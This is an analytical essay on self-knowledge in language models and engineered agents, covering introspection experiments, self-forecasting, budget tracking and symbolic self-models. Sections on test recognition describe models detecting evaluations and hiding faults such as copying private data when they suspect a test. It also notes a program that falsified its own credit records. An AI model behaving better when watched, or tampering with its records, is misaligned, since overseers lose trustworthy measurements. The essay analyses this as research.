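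How much a detection rate of 20 per cent shows depends on how often the model also answers yes when nothing was injected. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. If the model answers yes in 20 of the first group and none of the second, every yes is correct. If it also answers yes in 15 of the second group, only 20 of its 35 yes answers are correct, or 57 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. The difference between 20 and 15 could also easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

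A model that gives no false alarms in 100 trials may still give them occasionally. If its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of giving none in 100 trials. Even at that rate, about 87 per cent of its yes answers would be correct. Its no answers are much less reliable. In the example without false alarms, 80 of the model's 180 no answers are wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives figures for three versions of the open model Gemma 3 27B. The base model has learned only to predict text, and the tuned model has also been trained as an assistant. In the third version, the researchers removed an internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests. The last column assumes equal numbers of trials with and without an injection.

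| Version | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one | Yes answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| Tuned | 10.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Tuned, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% |

After an injection, the base model answers yes almost four times as often as the tuned one, but its answers don't indicate whether an injection occurred. The third version suggests that assistant training also makes models deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise examined the probabilities that open models give to possible answers, and found signals of detection in all three models tested.

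### What the model notices

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four, regardless of which concept was injected. The model apparently detected something unusual and then guessed the concept.

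They also found a subtler yes-bias. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that at the same layer, so some detection remains after allowing for the bias. A control question about breathing underwater would have missed the bias, which affected only questions that resembled the real one.

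Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported the odd prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't separate the two cases reliably. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, whether it came from the prompt or from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't establish that the models introspect, but they leave open whether the models do.

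One of Lindsey's other experiments is harder to explain this way. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude tended to accept it as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended partly on the earlier activations.

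A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed what the model did, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, by 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

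### Comparing an explanation with the mechanism

If researchers can trace how a model reached an answer, they can check its explanation directly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

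This comparison can show when a model's explanation imitates human text, because the school method differs from the traced mechanism. Both methods produce 95, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The test is hard to apply widely, though, because researchers must first work out the mechanism. Lindsey cites such descriptions of calculations as self-reports that fail the basic requirement of accuracy.

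Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can also omit things that influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their written reasoning mentioned them. Models also increasingly reason without writing anything down, so written reasoning is only a partial self-report.

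### Forecasting success

A model with accurate self-knowledge should be able to predict which tasks it will fail. Unlike a program with a performance profile, it usually must do so without a record of its past results. Suppose a model's forecast chances of success average 80 per cent over 100 tasks, but it solves only 60, making it overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its forecasts may still be useful if they are higher for the tasks it solves than for those it fails, because a user can lower them all by a fixed amount.

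*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that all the models tested overestimated how many single-step tasks they would solve, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. The experiment left out hidden reasoning because a model that can reason before it replies might solve the task first and then present the result as a forecast. Only the Claude models became better at telling the tasks apart as their general ability increased.

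Comparing a model's forecasts for solved and unsolved tasks rules out general optimism, because a model that always forecasts 90 per cent doesn't distinguish between them. But a model could still separate them using general knowledge of which tasks are hard. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models' predictions of how well they would do in different subjects had a correlation of 0.43 with their results. The predictions were almost as good (0.40) when the question was about AI agents in general. The average of other models' results was a much better predictor (0.83). The same subjects are hard for most models, so a good forecast of this kind needs very little self-knowledge.

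### Whether to call it introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a modest definition under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They applied the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. This can't be true, and they attributed the claim to imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent answers that its temperature was low. They counted this as introspection because the temperature had affected the answers, and the answers had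 led to the report. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people also learn about their own minds partly by interpreting their own behaviour.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues objected that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. They proposed that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation. They then repeated the sampling temperature test with four models. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

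The result with Llama and GPT-4o comes closer to the stricter definition, and so does the detection of injections, since an outsider who reads only the text could not detect them. Every answer a model gives depends on its activations, so Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent those activations as states of its own, which they compare with reflection in programming languages. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold would pass many detection tests without representing anything about itself.

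Some researchers have looked inside models for something richer than such a rule. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to two stages, in which components that respond to many kinds of disturbance switch off others that normally produce the answer "no". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that before models answer, they process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. It calls this functional metacognition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) adds that the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise in the model itself. The mechanism is therefore less likely to respond only to artificial injections, although the models in that experiment had been trained to make such reports.

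Part of the dispute is over how strict the definition of introspection should be. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, according to a well-known theory of human introspection, people also correctly sense that something has happened but invent an account of what it was. A standard that excludes Qwen for guessing "apple" might exclude people too. A developer who hopes to rely on a model's own account instead of outside testing needs the stricter definition, because a report that an outsider could produce just as easily adds nothing to the tests.

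## Adding an explicit self-model to a trained model

A builder who can't rely on a language model's account of itself can keep some of the missing records outside the model, in ordinary code. The simplest addition is a few sentences in the model's instructions saying, for instance, which tasks it tends to fail. The code can also log the model's attempts and show it how much of its budget is left. A builder who can train the model can reward it for reaching answers with less computation. The largest addition is a separate controller, possibly another language model, that decides what to work on next.

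### Telling the model about itself

Telling a model a fact helps only if the model uses it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models received a series of labels that mostly fitted a simple rule, and had to decide whether to pay for a predictor that could handle more complicated rules. Paying is worthwhile if the expected gain per round times the number of rounds left exceeds the price.

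When the models had only the observations, their decisions never changed, even where their predictions had begun to shift towards the more complicated rule. When the prompt included the expected gain, the models responded to it but largely ignored the price and the number of rounds. The three models that could also reason at length weighed the gain, price and number of rounds in about the right proportions.

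Showing larger models a running budget has helped them. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. After each search or page visit, their program added a line to the prompt showing how many had been used and how many were left. With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, this tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of questions from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. With the tracker and a budget of only 10 of each, the agent scored 12.8 per cent, about the same as it had without the tracker on the larger budget, and cost 31 per cent less.

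Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches per question, though it was allowed 100. It tended to stop because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. But the tracker also opened with advice on how to search at different budget levels, so its numbers alone may not explain the gain.

Sharing a budget among several tasks is harder. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models an exam that showed how many points each question was worth, with one allowance of tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning about the whole exam. The models failed to ration the tokens across the questions.

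### Charging for computation during training

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. It compares how probable the model finds the correct answer with and without its written reasoning, then subtracts a charge for length:

```
reward = log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning)
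         - log P(correct answer, given the question alone)
         - 0.1 × log(number of reasoning tokens)
```

Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the gain is 1.39 and the penalty is 0.46, so the reward is 0.93. If 200 tokens would raise the probability to 0.82, the gain is 1.41, the penalty is 0.53 and the reward is 0.88, which is lower than for the shorter reasoning.

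For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. Of those that led to the correct answer, the program kept the one with the highest reward. It then fine-tuned the model on the pieces it had kept and repeated the process. Three small models trained this way wrote 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than models trained by a similar method that selected only for correct answers, with about the same accuracy. They also wrote more on harder questions. Mistral 7B averaged 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones, compared with 98 and 149 under the other method.

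Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so the model can't calculate it when in use. Training makes the model think for longer about harder questions, but it doesn't produce a separate number that a program could read or correct. If computation became cheaper, the builder would have to retrain the model. De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test the method on agents, where a wrong action can ruin the steps that follow.

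### When extra computation makes things worse

In the classical theory, a computation's expected value is never negative if we ignore the time and other resources it uses, because a program can always keep its original choice and the theory assumes that its revised ratings are sound. If they aren't, computing can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the courier correctly rates route A at 10 and route B at 8, but a faulty calculation then raises B's rating to 14. The courier switches to B and loses 2.

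Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, measured such losses in agents built on three small language models. At any step, an agent could take the first action it proposed or use extra computation to try out several actions and choose among them. On Plancraft, a set of crafting tasks based on Minecraft, the agent built on Qwen3-4B succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time with no extra computation and 16.3 per cent of the time with a method that used a fixed amount. The same model proposed and judged the actions, so more computation could build on a mistake instead of correcting it.

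Many systems compute more when the model is uncertain, measuring uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between this uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation. A positive correlation means that extra computation helped more when the model was less certain.

| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
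| Answering questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Writing programs (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

They explain the reversals by distinguishing two causes of uncertainty. If the courier is unsure because two open routes look equally good, simulating both may reveal the better one. But if it doesn't know whether the bridge is open, simulating trips on the same map won't help it find out, and may make it confident in a wrong choice.

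Suppose extra computation raises the success rate by 20 percentage points when the courier is choosing between open routes, and lowers it by 10 points when information is missing. Using extra computation whenever the courier is uncertain then raises the success rate by 5 points on average if half of the uncertain cases are choices between open routes, but lowers it by 4 points if only a fifth are. The proportion depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may have information that another lacks.

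An experiment on HotpotQA only partly supports this explanation. Qwen3's correlation started at −0.04 in that experiment, well above the −0.33 in the table. Giving the agent the relevant evidence raised the correlation to +0.31, as expected. But restricting the evidence, which should have lowered the correlation, raised it to +0.12.

Li and colleagues ran the agent with and without extra computation from each of a random set of steps and recorded which did better. They then fitted a simple formula for each model and task to predict when extra computation helps. The formula had the best success rate, or tied for it, in most comparisons with other methods. Reversing its weights lowered success by 23 to 37 points on the three tasks with the strongest signals. On Plancraft with Qwen3, however, the formula reached only 23.3 per cent, which was worse than never using extra computation.

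### Acting on a model's estimates

Even a poor self-estimate can be useful if code acts on it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task. They replayed each run up to successive points and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. Every model underestimated the budget it needed more often than it overestimated it, on every kind of task. After 60 per cent of the budget had gone in runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time.

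Stopping each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are before subtracting the tokens needed to ask for the estimates.

Deciding when to use a tool raises a similar problem. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 describe people, places and other things that users had asked about. It scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Choosing with hindsight would have scored 0.94, so letting the model choose achieved none of the possible improvement.

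For each of six open models, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether it needed help. When the models could search on only 40 per cent of the questions, the classifier raised Gemma 3's score from 0.67 to 0.71. This comparison favours the classifier, because the classifier ranked all the questions beforehand, while the experimenters granted the model's own requests in order until the searches ran out. When the tool was a calculator, the classifier lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a tool will help is harder than predicting whether the model needs help, because the benefit also depends on what the tool returns.

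Deadlines add another way to misjudge the value of thinking. *Late but Valuable* (2026) studies models that must decide within 2.1 to 60 seconds whether to stop work on a laboratory sample. It compares two forecasts, one that multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers, and one that pairs each answer's value with its arrival time. Suppose half the answers arrive on time and are worth 1 each, while the rest would have been worth 9 each but count for nothing because they are late. The first forecast gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, but the true average is 0.5.

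### A controller that chooses the work

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave the choice of what to do next to a controller with a reasoning process of its own. The controller and the workers it directs use the same language model. The controller repeats four stages:

```
assess:   update a short summary of what the run has established
propose:  list possible next pieces of work, without seeing the budget
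evaluate: rate each as high, medium or low value, given the calls left
dispatch: send the chosen work to workers, or submit a stored answer
```

They compared this meta-reasoning agent with a direct agent that chose each action in a single call after reading the full history. Both agents had the same workers and the same limit of 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench. The table shows the meta-reasoning agent's lead in percentage points.

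| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 proofs) | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| LongCoT-mini (507 long reasoning problems) | 9.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| ProgramBench (200 programs to rebuild) | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

Luck probably doesn't explain a lead in all 12 comparisons, but some of the margins are tiny. A single proof accounts for 3.3 points on the first test.

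The experiment doesn't show which part of the design helps. Unlike the direct agent, the meta-reasoning agent had a short summary instead of the full history and used four stages instead of one call. The two agents also had different access to stored notes. Dahal and colleagues didn't remove these features one at a time, so their comparison measures only the combined effect.

The agents also used different shares of their allowed calls. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the meta-reasoning agent used nearly all of them, while the direct agent used about 18 per cent, although the program showed it how many remained. Working longer may account for some of the meta-reasoning agent's lead, but probably not all. With Opus 4.8, the direct agent increased its calls from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent.

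The controller's own calls count toward the same budget, and each cycle uses about four calls before any worker starts. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls on ProgramBench, the meta-reasoning agent scored 56.6 per cent and the direct agent scored 62.7 per cent. The meta-reasoning agent scored higher than the direct agent only with a larger budget.

A controller that reviews the work can judge it better than the worker that produced it. On Gemini's proofs, the controller's verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the workers' own confidence, which is barely better than chance. The gap was much smaller with the other models. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the controller did worse than direct control, apparently because further checking sometimes cast doubt on an answer that was already right.

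### Ten calls for the courier

Suppose the courier's software now includes a language model, and the bridge has just closed. A controller can call the model up to 10 times, each time to try to repair the old route or plan a new one. A separate program checks whether the result is usable. The true chance of success is 10 per cent for a repair and 20 per cent for a new plan, regardless of earlier attempts.

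With correct estimates, the controller would use every call to generate new plans until one worked, and would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent chance of finding a usable route. If the model's estimate of the chance of a successful repair were 40 per cent, the controller would use all ten calls for repairs, and its chance would fall to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

A log can recover much of this loss. If the controller's code counts failed repairs and switches to new plans after five, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

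If the model had doubled both estimates, to 20 and 40 per cent, the controller would still have chosen new plans, but it could have continued when it should have stopped. Suppose a usable route adds 4 to the score and each call subtracts 1. The expected change from a new plan is 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2, so the courier should stop. With the doubled estimate, the expected change appears to be 0.6, so the controller keeps going.

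Careful deliberation could avoid these mistakes, but it would also use up calls. If choosing the right option takes four of the ten calls, the six left for new plans give a 74 per cent chance of success. That is better than spending all ten on repairs but worse than spending all ten on new plans. Deliberating is better than choosing quickly only if the quick choice would be right less than about 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With 100 calls available, using four to deliberate would make little difference.

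### Which parts are causally connected

The courier's call counter meets Maes's full definition of causal connection. The code lowers the counter after each call and blocks further calls when it reaches zero. If somebody changes the counter to 3, the courier can make three more calls, just as changing the stored position of Maes's robot arm moves the arm.

The line "3 calls remain" in the prompt is only a copy of the count in the code. Changing the line doesn't change how many calls the code will allow, and the model may ignore it. Wu and colleagues found that models often exceeded budgets stated in their prompts.

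| Part | Do changes in the system update it? | Does changing it affect the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Call counter | Yes, after every call | Yes, the code enforces it |
| Budget shown in the prompt | Yes, if the code copies the counter | Only if the model uses it |
| Log of attempts | Yes, the code records each result | Only if the code or the model uses it |
| Success estimates | Only if something revises them from results | Yes, if the controller's code chooses by them |
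| Sentence about the model's weaknesses | No, somebody has to edit it | Only if the model uses it |

When the controller is a language model, as in Dahal and colleagues' system, its estimates are also text. A rating of "high value" affects the run only if the model takes it into account when making its recommendation. The limit on calls still holds, because code enforces it.

A builder can check whether the model uses a line of text by changing that line. On some runs, the program could show that two calls remain when there are really eight. If the model chooses the same work as when it is shown the true number, the displayed budget probably isn't influencing its choice.

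## How engineered and learned self-knowledge differ

A courier that runs on a language model, with added code that counts the model's calls, has two kinds of self-knowledge. One is the call count, which a programmer set up and can read at any time. The other is what the model learned about itself in training, which its developers may not know about.

| | Engineered self-representation | Learned self-knowledge |
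|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | A designer chooses the kinds of fact, and sensors or logs may supply the values | Training text and feedback |
| Causal connection | The designer can build it in | Experimenters have to demonstrate it |
| Coverage | Whatever the designer's theory has terms for | Whatever training happened to teach |
| Who can read it | The program, and anyone who knows the notation | Researchers, indirectly, from answers and activations |
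| Typical failures | Missing, false or outdated entries | Imitation, guesswork, and answers that vary with the question |
| Removal | Delete the entry and anything that implies it | Retrain the model, then test whether the knowledge is gone |

In *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL*, Majkić (2026) makes a similar comparison and favours engineered self-knowledge. In his robot design, the logical term "I" names the program that coordinates all the others, and the robot can store statements such as "I know that I am running the grasping routine". He argues that a language model has only a statistical pattern in place of this term, and that the model's identity varies with the session and the prompt.

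Majkić fairly describes how people build the two systems, but he goes too far when he treats a model's self-knowledge as purely a matter of how it talks. When experimenters altered a model's activations without changing its text, the model could sometimes report the change, so at least some of its reports depend on its internal state.

Engineered and learned self-knowledge also overlap. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 36 systems that keep memories of their own processing. The designers of one, KS02, chose what it recorded, but the program learned which events occurred in every cycle of normal running and later treated a missing event as a sign of damage. Developers can also teach a model about itself on purpose. *AI Awareness* lists a project that collected questions a particular model couldn't answer and trained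 the model to refuse them.

The causal connection is harder to establish in a trained model. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) warns that features that look introspective may only link introspective questions to introspective text. For contrast, it describes agents that learned to detect a mismatch in an echo without seeing introspective language. The researchers confirmed this by removing the echo instead of asking the agents.

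Even a successful experiment of this kind usually tests for an effect in only one direction. Injections show that a change in a model can change its report. To test whether a change in the report can also change the model's behavior, an experimenter could train a model to describe itself as bad at arithmetic and see whether it starts to use a calculator more often.

### "Can you finish this in ten minutes?"

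Suppose a dispatcher asks the courier whether it can deliver a parcel 3 kilometres away in ten minutes. The courier drives at 20 kilometres an hour, so the trip takes 9 minutes, and its profile puts planning at 16 seconds, so it answers yes. But customers take about two minutes to come to the door, and the designer didn't include this wait in the calculation. The parcel arrives more than a minute late, although every figure the courier used was correct.

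A builder who reads the calculation can see that the wait is missing and add it, and the courier will then answer no. To explain a delay, a program also needs terms for its cause. McCarthy wanted a theorem-proving program called SNARK to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. It would need a record of its lemmas and a way to recognise when two were equivalent.

Suppose somebody asks a language model whether it can repair a software fault in ten minutes. Its training data probably includes many programmers' estimates, so its answer may describe how long a person would take. It also has no direct measure of its own speed unless the surrounding code supplies a clock. If its estimates stay the same when it is moved to a computer that runs it twice as fast, they don't depend on its actual speed. The courier's stored profile would also be out of date after such a move,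 but its builder can replace the old measurements.

The question is also ambiguous, because "you" could mean the model alone or include the program that tests its repair. The model might write the repair in 2 minutes, while the test takes 12. McCarthy remarked that a person's boundary is the skin, but that the boundary of a computer system may be somewhat arbitrary. The courier's designer decides which times to add up. The model has to infer what "you" covers, but it may account for the 12-minute test even if nobody listed it, whereas the courier could never have accounted for the customer's door on its own.

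### "Are you being tested?"

An ordinary courier program has no term for a test, so it can't determine whether it is being tested. If its builder included the rule "treat anything you can't establish as false", it will answer that it isn't, even during a test.

Schubert describes the same mistake with a robot whose owner asks whether anybody telephoned. The robot shouldn't say no merely because it can't derive that there was a call, since it may have been out of earshot. It should reason that it was awake and near the telephone, that it would have heard a ring and remembered it, and that it remembers none. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the builder can inspect these premises and look for the false one. The courier would need a premise such as "if this were a test, I would know", and its builder may have good reason to leave that out.

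A designer can give the courier both the concept of a test and the evidence for recognising one, for instance with a rule that any order from account 12 is a test. The courier will then recognise only tests that use account 12, so a tester can avoid recognition by ordering from another account. The designer can also search for every rule that mentions tests and see what the courier does differently when it recognises one.

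Removing the concept doesn't guarantee that a test is realistic. If every trial takes place in an empty yard, a faulty rule about pedestrians never runs, and the courier performs better than it would in town.

A trained model may recognise a test from cues that nobody listed, so a tester has no list of cues to remove. It might notice that every message in an inbox dates from the same morning, or that a password has been left in plain sight. The models in *EvalDetectBench* distinguished records of evaluations from records of ordinary use well above chance. A model can also be wrong, because a real company that has just opened might have only one morning's messages.

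### How recognition changes a test's result

Suppose an agent copies private data in 10 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. It suspects a test in 60 per cent of test runs and in 5 per cent of real ones. The fault will then appear in 4 per cent of test runs but 9.5 per cent of real ones. If a later version suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, and the agent appears to have improved.

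A tester who knew that the agent recognised 60 per cent of tests could divide the observed 4 per cent by the remaining 0.4 to recover the true figure of 10 per cent. This works only if the agent would otherwise have behaved the same way in the recognised tests as in the others. It might not have, because elaborate traps are probably easier to recognise and may also be more tempting. The correction is also less useful when the agent recognises nearly every test, because the fault then rarely appears. If the agent recognises 99 per cent of tests, there is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs will never show the fault.

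The effect has appeared in the experiments on covert actions that *Xeno-Interpretability* cites. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if a model took more risks in a test because it inferred that nobody would be harmed.

Asking a model whether it suspects a test can raise that suspicion. The builder of an engineered agent can read the agent's stored entry instead of asking. With a model, the tester can copy the conversation up to some point, question the copy, and let the original continue. The copy's answer is still only a report, so a better check is to run the same task with and without a suspected cue. If the fault appears in 9 per cent of runs without the cue and 3 per cent with it, the cue affects the behaviour, regardless of the model's answer.

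### Finding the extent of situational awareness

A builder can list everything the courier stores about its circumstances, but the courier can also infer facts that aren't on the list. If its memory contains "parcel 7 came from account 12" and "account 12 sends only tests", it can conclude that parcel 7 is a test. The builder therefore has to work out these consequences too, which is feasible for a small memory and simple rules but much harder in a rich logic.

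A language model comes with no list of what it knows about itself, so testers have to measure that knowledge, and a failed test is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to pick out their own writing. Only four ever named themselves as the source of a text, and accuracy rarely exceeded chance. The models' guesses strongly favoured the GPT and Claude families, which they often associated with good writing. A model that always credits good writing to a famous rival might do badly even if it could recognise its own style, so the result doesn't show that the ability is absent. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether models recognise themselves.

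The 2026 survey *Metacognition in LLMs* also reports that results depend on how the experimenter asks for a model's confidence, and that a model may judge itself well in one subject but poorly in another. A tester who measures a model's self-knowledge in mathematics therefore can't assume the same level in medicine.

Engineered self-knowledge is also easier to remove. To remove the courier's record that account 12 sends tests, the builder deletes the entry and checks that nothing else implies it. A model may have learned from thousands of documents that developers test models. A developer could filter these out before training, but the remaining text would still describe school exams, mystery shoppers and software testing, and a capable model might infer from these that developers test models too.

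Training a finished model to deny that it recognises tests is easier than removing its ability to recognise them, but the denial may only hide that ability. Similarly, Gemma reported injections far more often after researchers removed an internal pattern behind refusals, so it had kept an ability that it mostly denied. After an attempt at removal, testers should therefore compare the model's behaviour with and without cues that it is being tested, because its answers about recognising tests could change while its behaviour stays the same.

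### Schubert's criteria

Schubert's standard for explicit self-awareness gives another way to compare the two kinds. He required self-knowledge to meet three conditions:

1. It has a form that people can readily examine and interpret.
2. The agent can display it, preferably in ordinary language.
3. The agent can reason with it by the same processes as with its other knowledge.

He also expected the agent's model of itself to be as broad as a person's.

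Language models don't meet the first condition. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Soar, which stores explicit symbols, with language models, which represent information as vectors (lists of numbers). Researchers have found symbol-like structures inside the models, but finding each one takes research. *Agentic Large Language Models* rates the behavioural evidence for self-knowledge as growing, but the evidence about its internal representation and the evidence about its mechanisms as sparse. For models' knowledge of the outside world, it rates all three kinds of evidence as growing.

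Language models look strongest on the second condition, displaying self-knowledge, because they can discuss themselves fluently. Schubert's program EPILOG needed its questions in logical notation and gave most of its answers the same way. But fluent talk meets the condition only if it comes from self-knowledge. When Claude described adding two numbers by the school method, it was displaying knowledge of how people add rather than of its own computation.

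The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Models trained only on examples of insecure code could describe the code they wrote as insecure, so what they learned from the examples was also available for describing themselves. But models have often failed to act on a budget stated plainly in their prompt.

The breadth of self-knowledge is also uneven. A language model has no record of its past conversations unless outside code supplies one. In 2005, Schubert imagined a robot that hears the full history of its own development and sums it up as a struggle over many years, with many small advances and setbacks. He knew of no good method for producing such summaries, but today's language models routinely write them when given such a record.

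Self-knowledge can meet all three criteria, which concern its form, and still be false. When a user asked EPILOG what it could do, it answered that it could help solve transportation problems, although it couldn't. Schubert's group had typed in the claim to show that the program could use such information. The claim met the criteria because it was readable, EPILOG displayed it, and the program reasoned with it as with any other fact.

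### Whether engineered self-knowledge is safer

Majkić argues for a design in which people fix a set of prohibitions that the robot can't modify, and a logical component checks every plan against them before the robot acts. The strongest argument for this design is that people can inspect the component. They can read a prohibition, find the rules that use it and correct a mistake in one place. They can also protect the records a program keeps about itself. As Nolte and colleagues explain, one of KS02's designers wanted its monitoring to be unchangeable, so that the monitored part of the program couldn't influence its own traces. EURISKO lacked this protection when its heuristic H59 falsified the credit records.

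A program can read a symbol without knowing what it means. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about the names they gave to parts of their programs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his advice that a researcher who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anybody still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a network that represents happiness as a state of mind. Renaming "state of mind" to "G1073" makes the network seem much less informative.

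The courier might have these two rules:

```
if sensor 3 reads below 20: SAFE-TO-CROSS = true
if SAFE-TO-CROSS: drive onto the bridge
```

Descriptive names such as SAFE-TO-CROSS may reassure an inspector. If the builder renames SAFE-TO-CROSS as G0034, the inspector has to ask what sensor 3 measures and whether a reading below 20 means that the bridge is safe. The same test applies to Majkić's robot, which uses the term "I" for its coordinating program. Whether it is called "I" or G0034, the term is useful only if the statements containing it change when the robot starts or stops a routine.

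McDermott's warning also applies to trained models. Researchers name the patterns in their activations only after training, and a pattern labelled "awareness of being tested" may respond to anything that resembles an exam. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, make a similar complaint about the word "introspection". In one technical sense, a model introspects when it correctly reports a fact that a stronger model can't recover, even with access to the first model's training data. Most readers take the word to mean looking into one's own mind, and researchers can benefit from that meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged. Renaming the ability would make the result sound less like a discovery about minds without changing Llama's advantage in predicting itself.

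Inspection is also poor at finding omissions. An inspector who reads all the courier's entries may find every one correct and still not notice that the wait at the customer's door is missing. Because self-knowledge is theory-relative, the inspector needs a separate list of what the courier should represent, and that list can have the same gap.

Evidence on engineered systems is also limited. Nolte and colleagues found that only six of the 36 systems had been tested quantitatively with and without their memories of their own processing. Five did consistently better with the memories. In one test, a tutoring program recommended usable resources 98 per cent of the time with them and 71 per cent without. The sixth, ACT-R, generally did worse with them, except on randomised or smaller versions of its problem. Nobody had compared the systems with one another on this point.

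Nearly all the tests used very limited settings. One system tended plants on a 10-by-10 board. Nolte and colleagues found only one real-world experiment, in which a robot played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe. Such systems may have behaved safely mainly because they had little opportunity to do harm. These tests provide little evidence of how an engineered self-model would perform in the work people now give to language-model agents.

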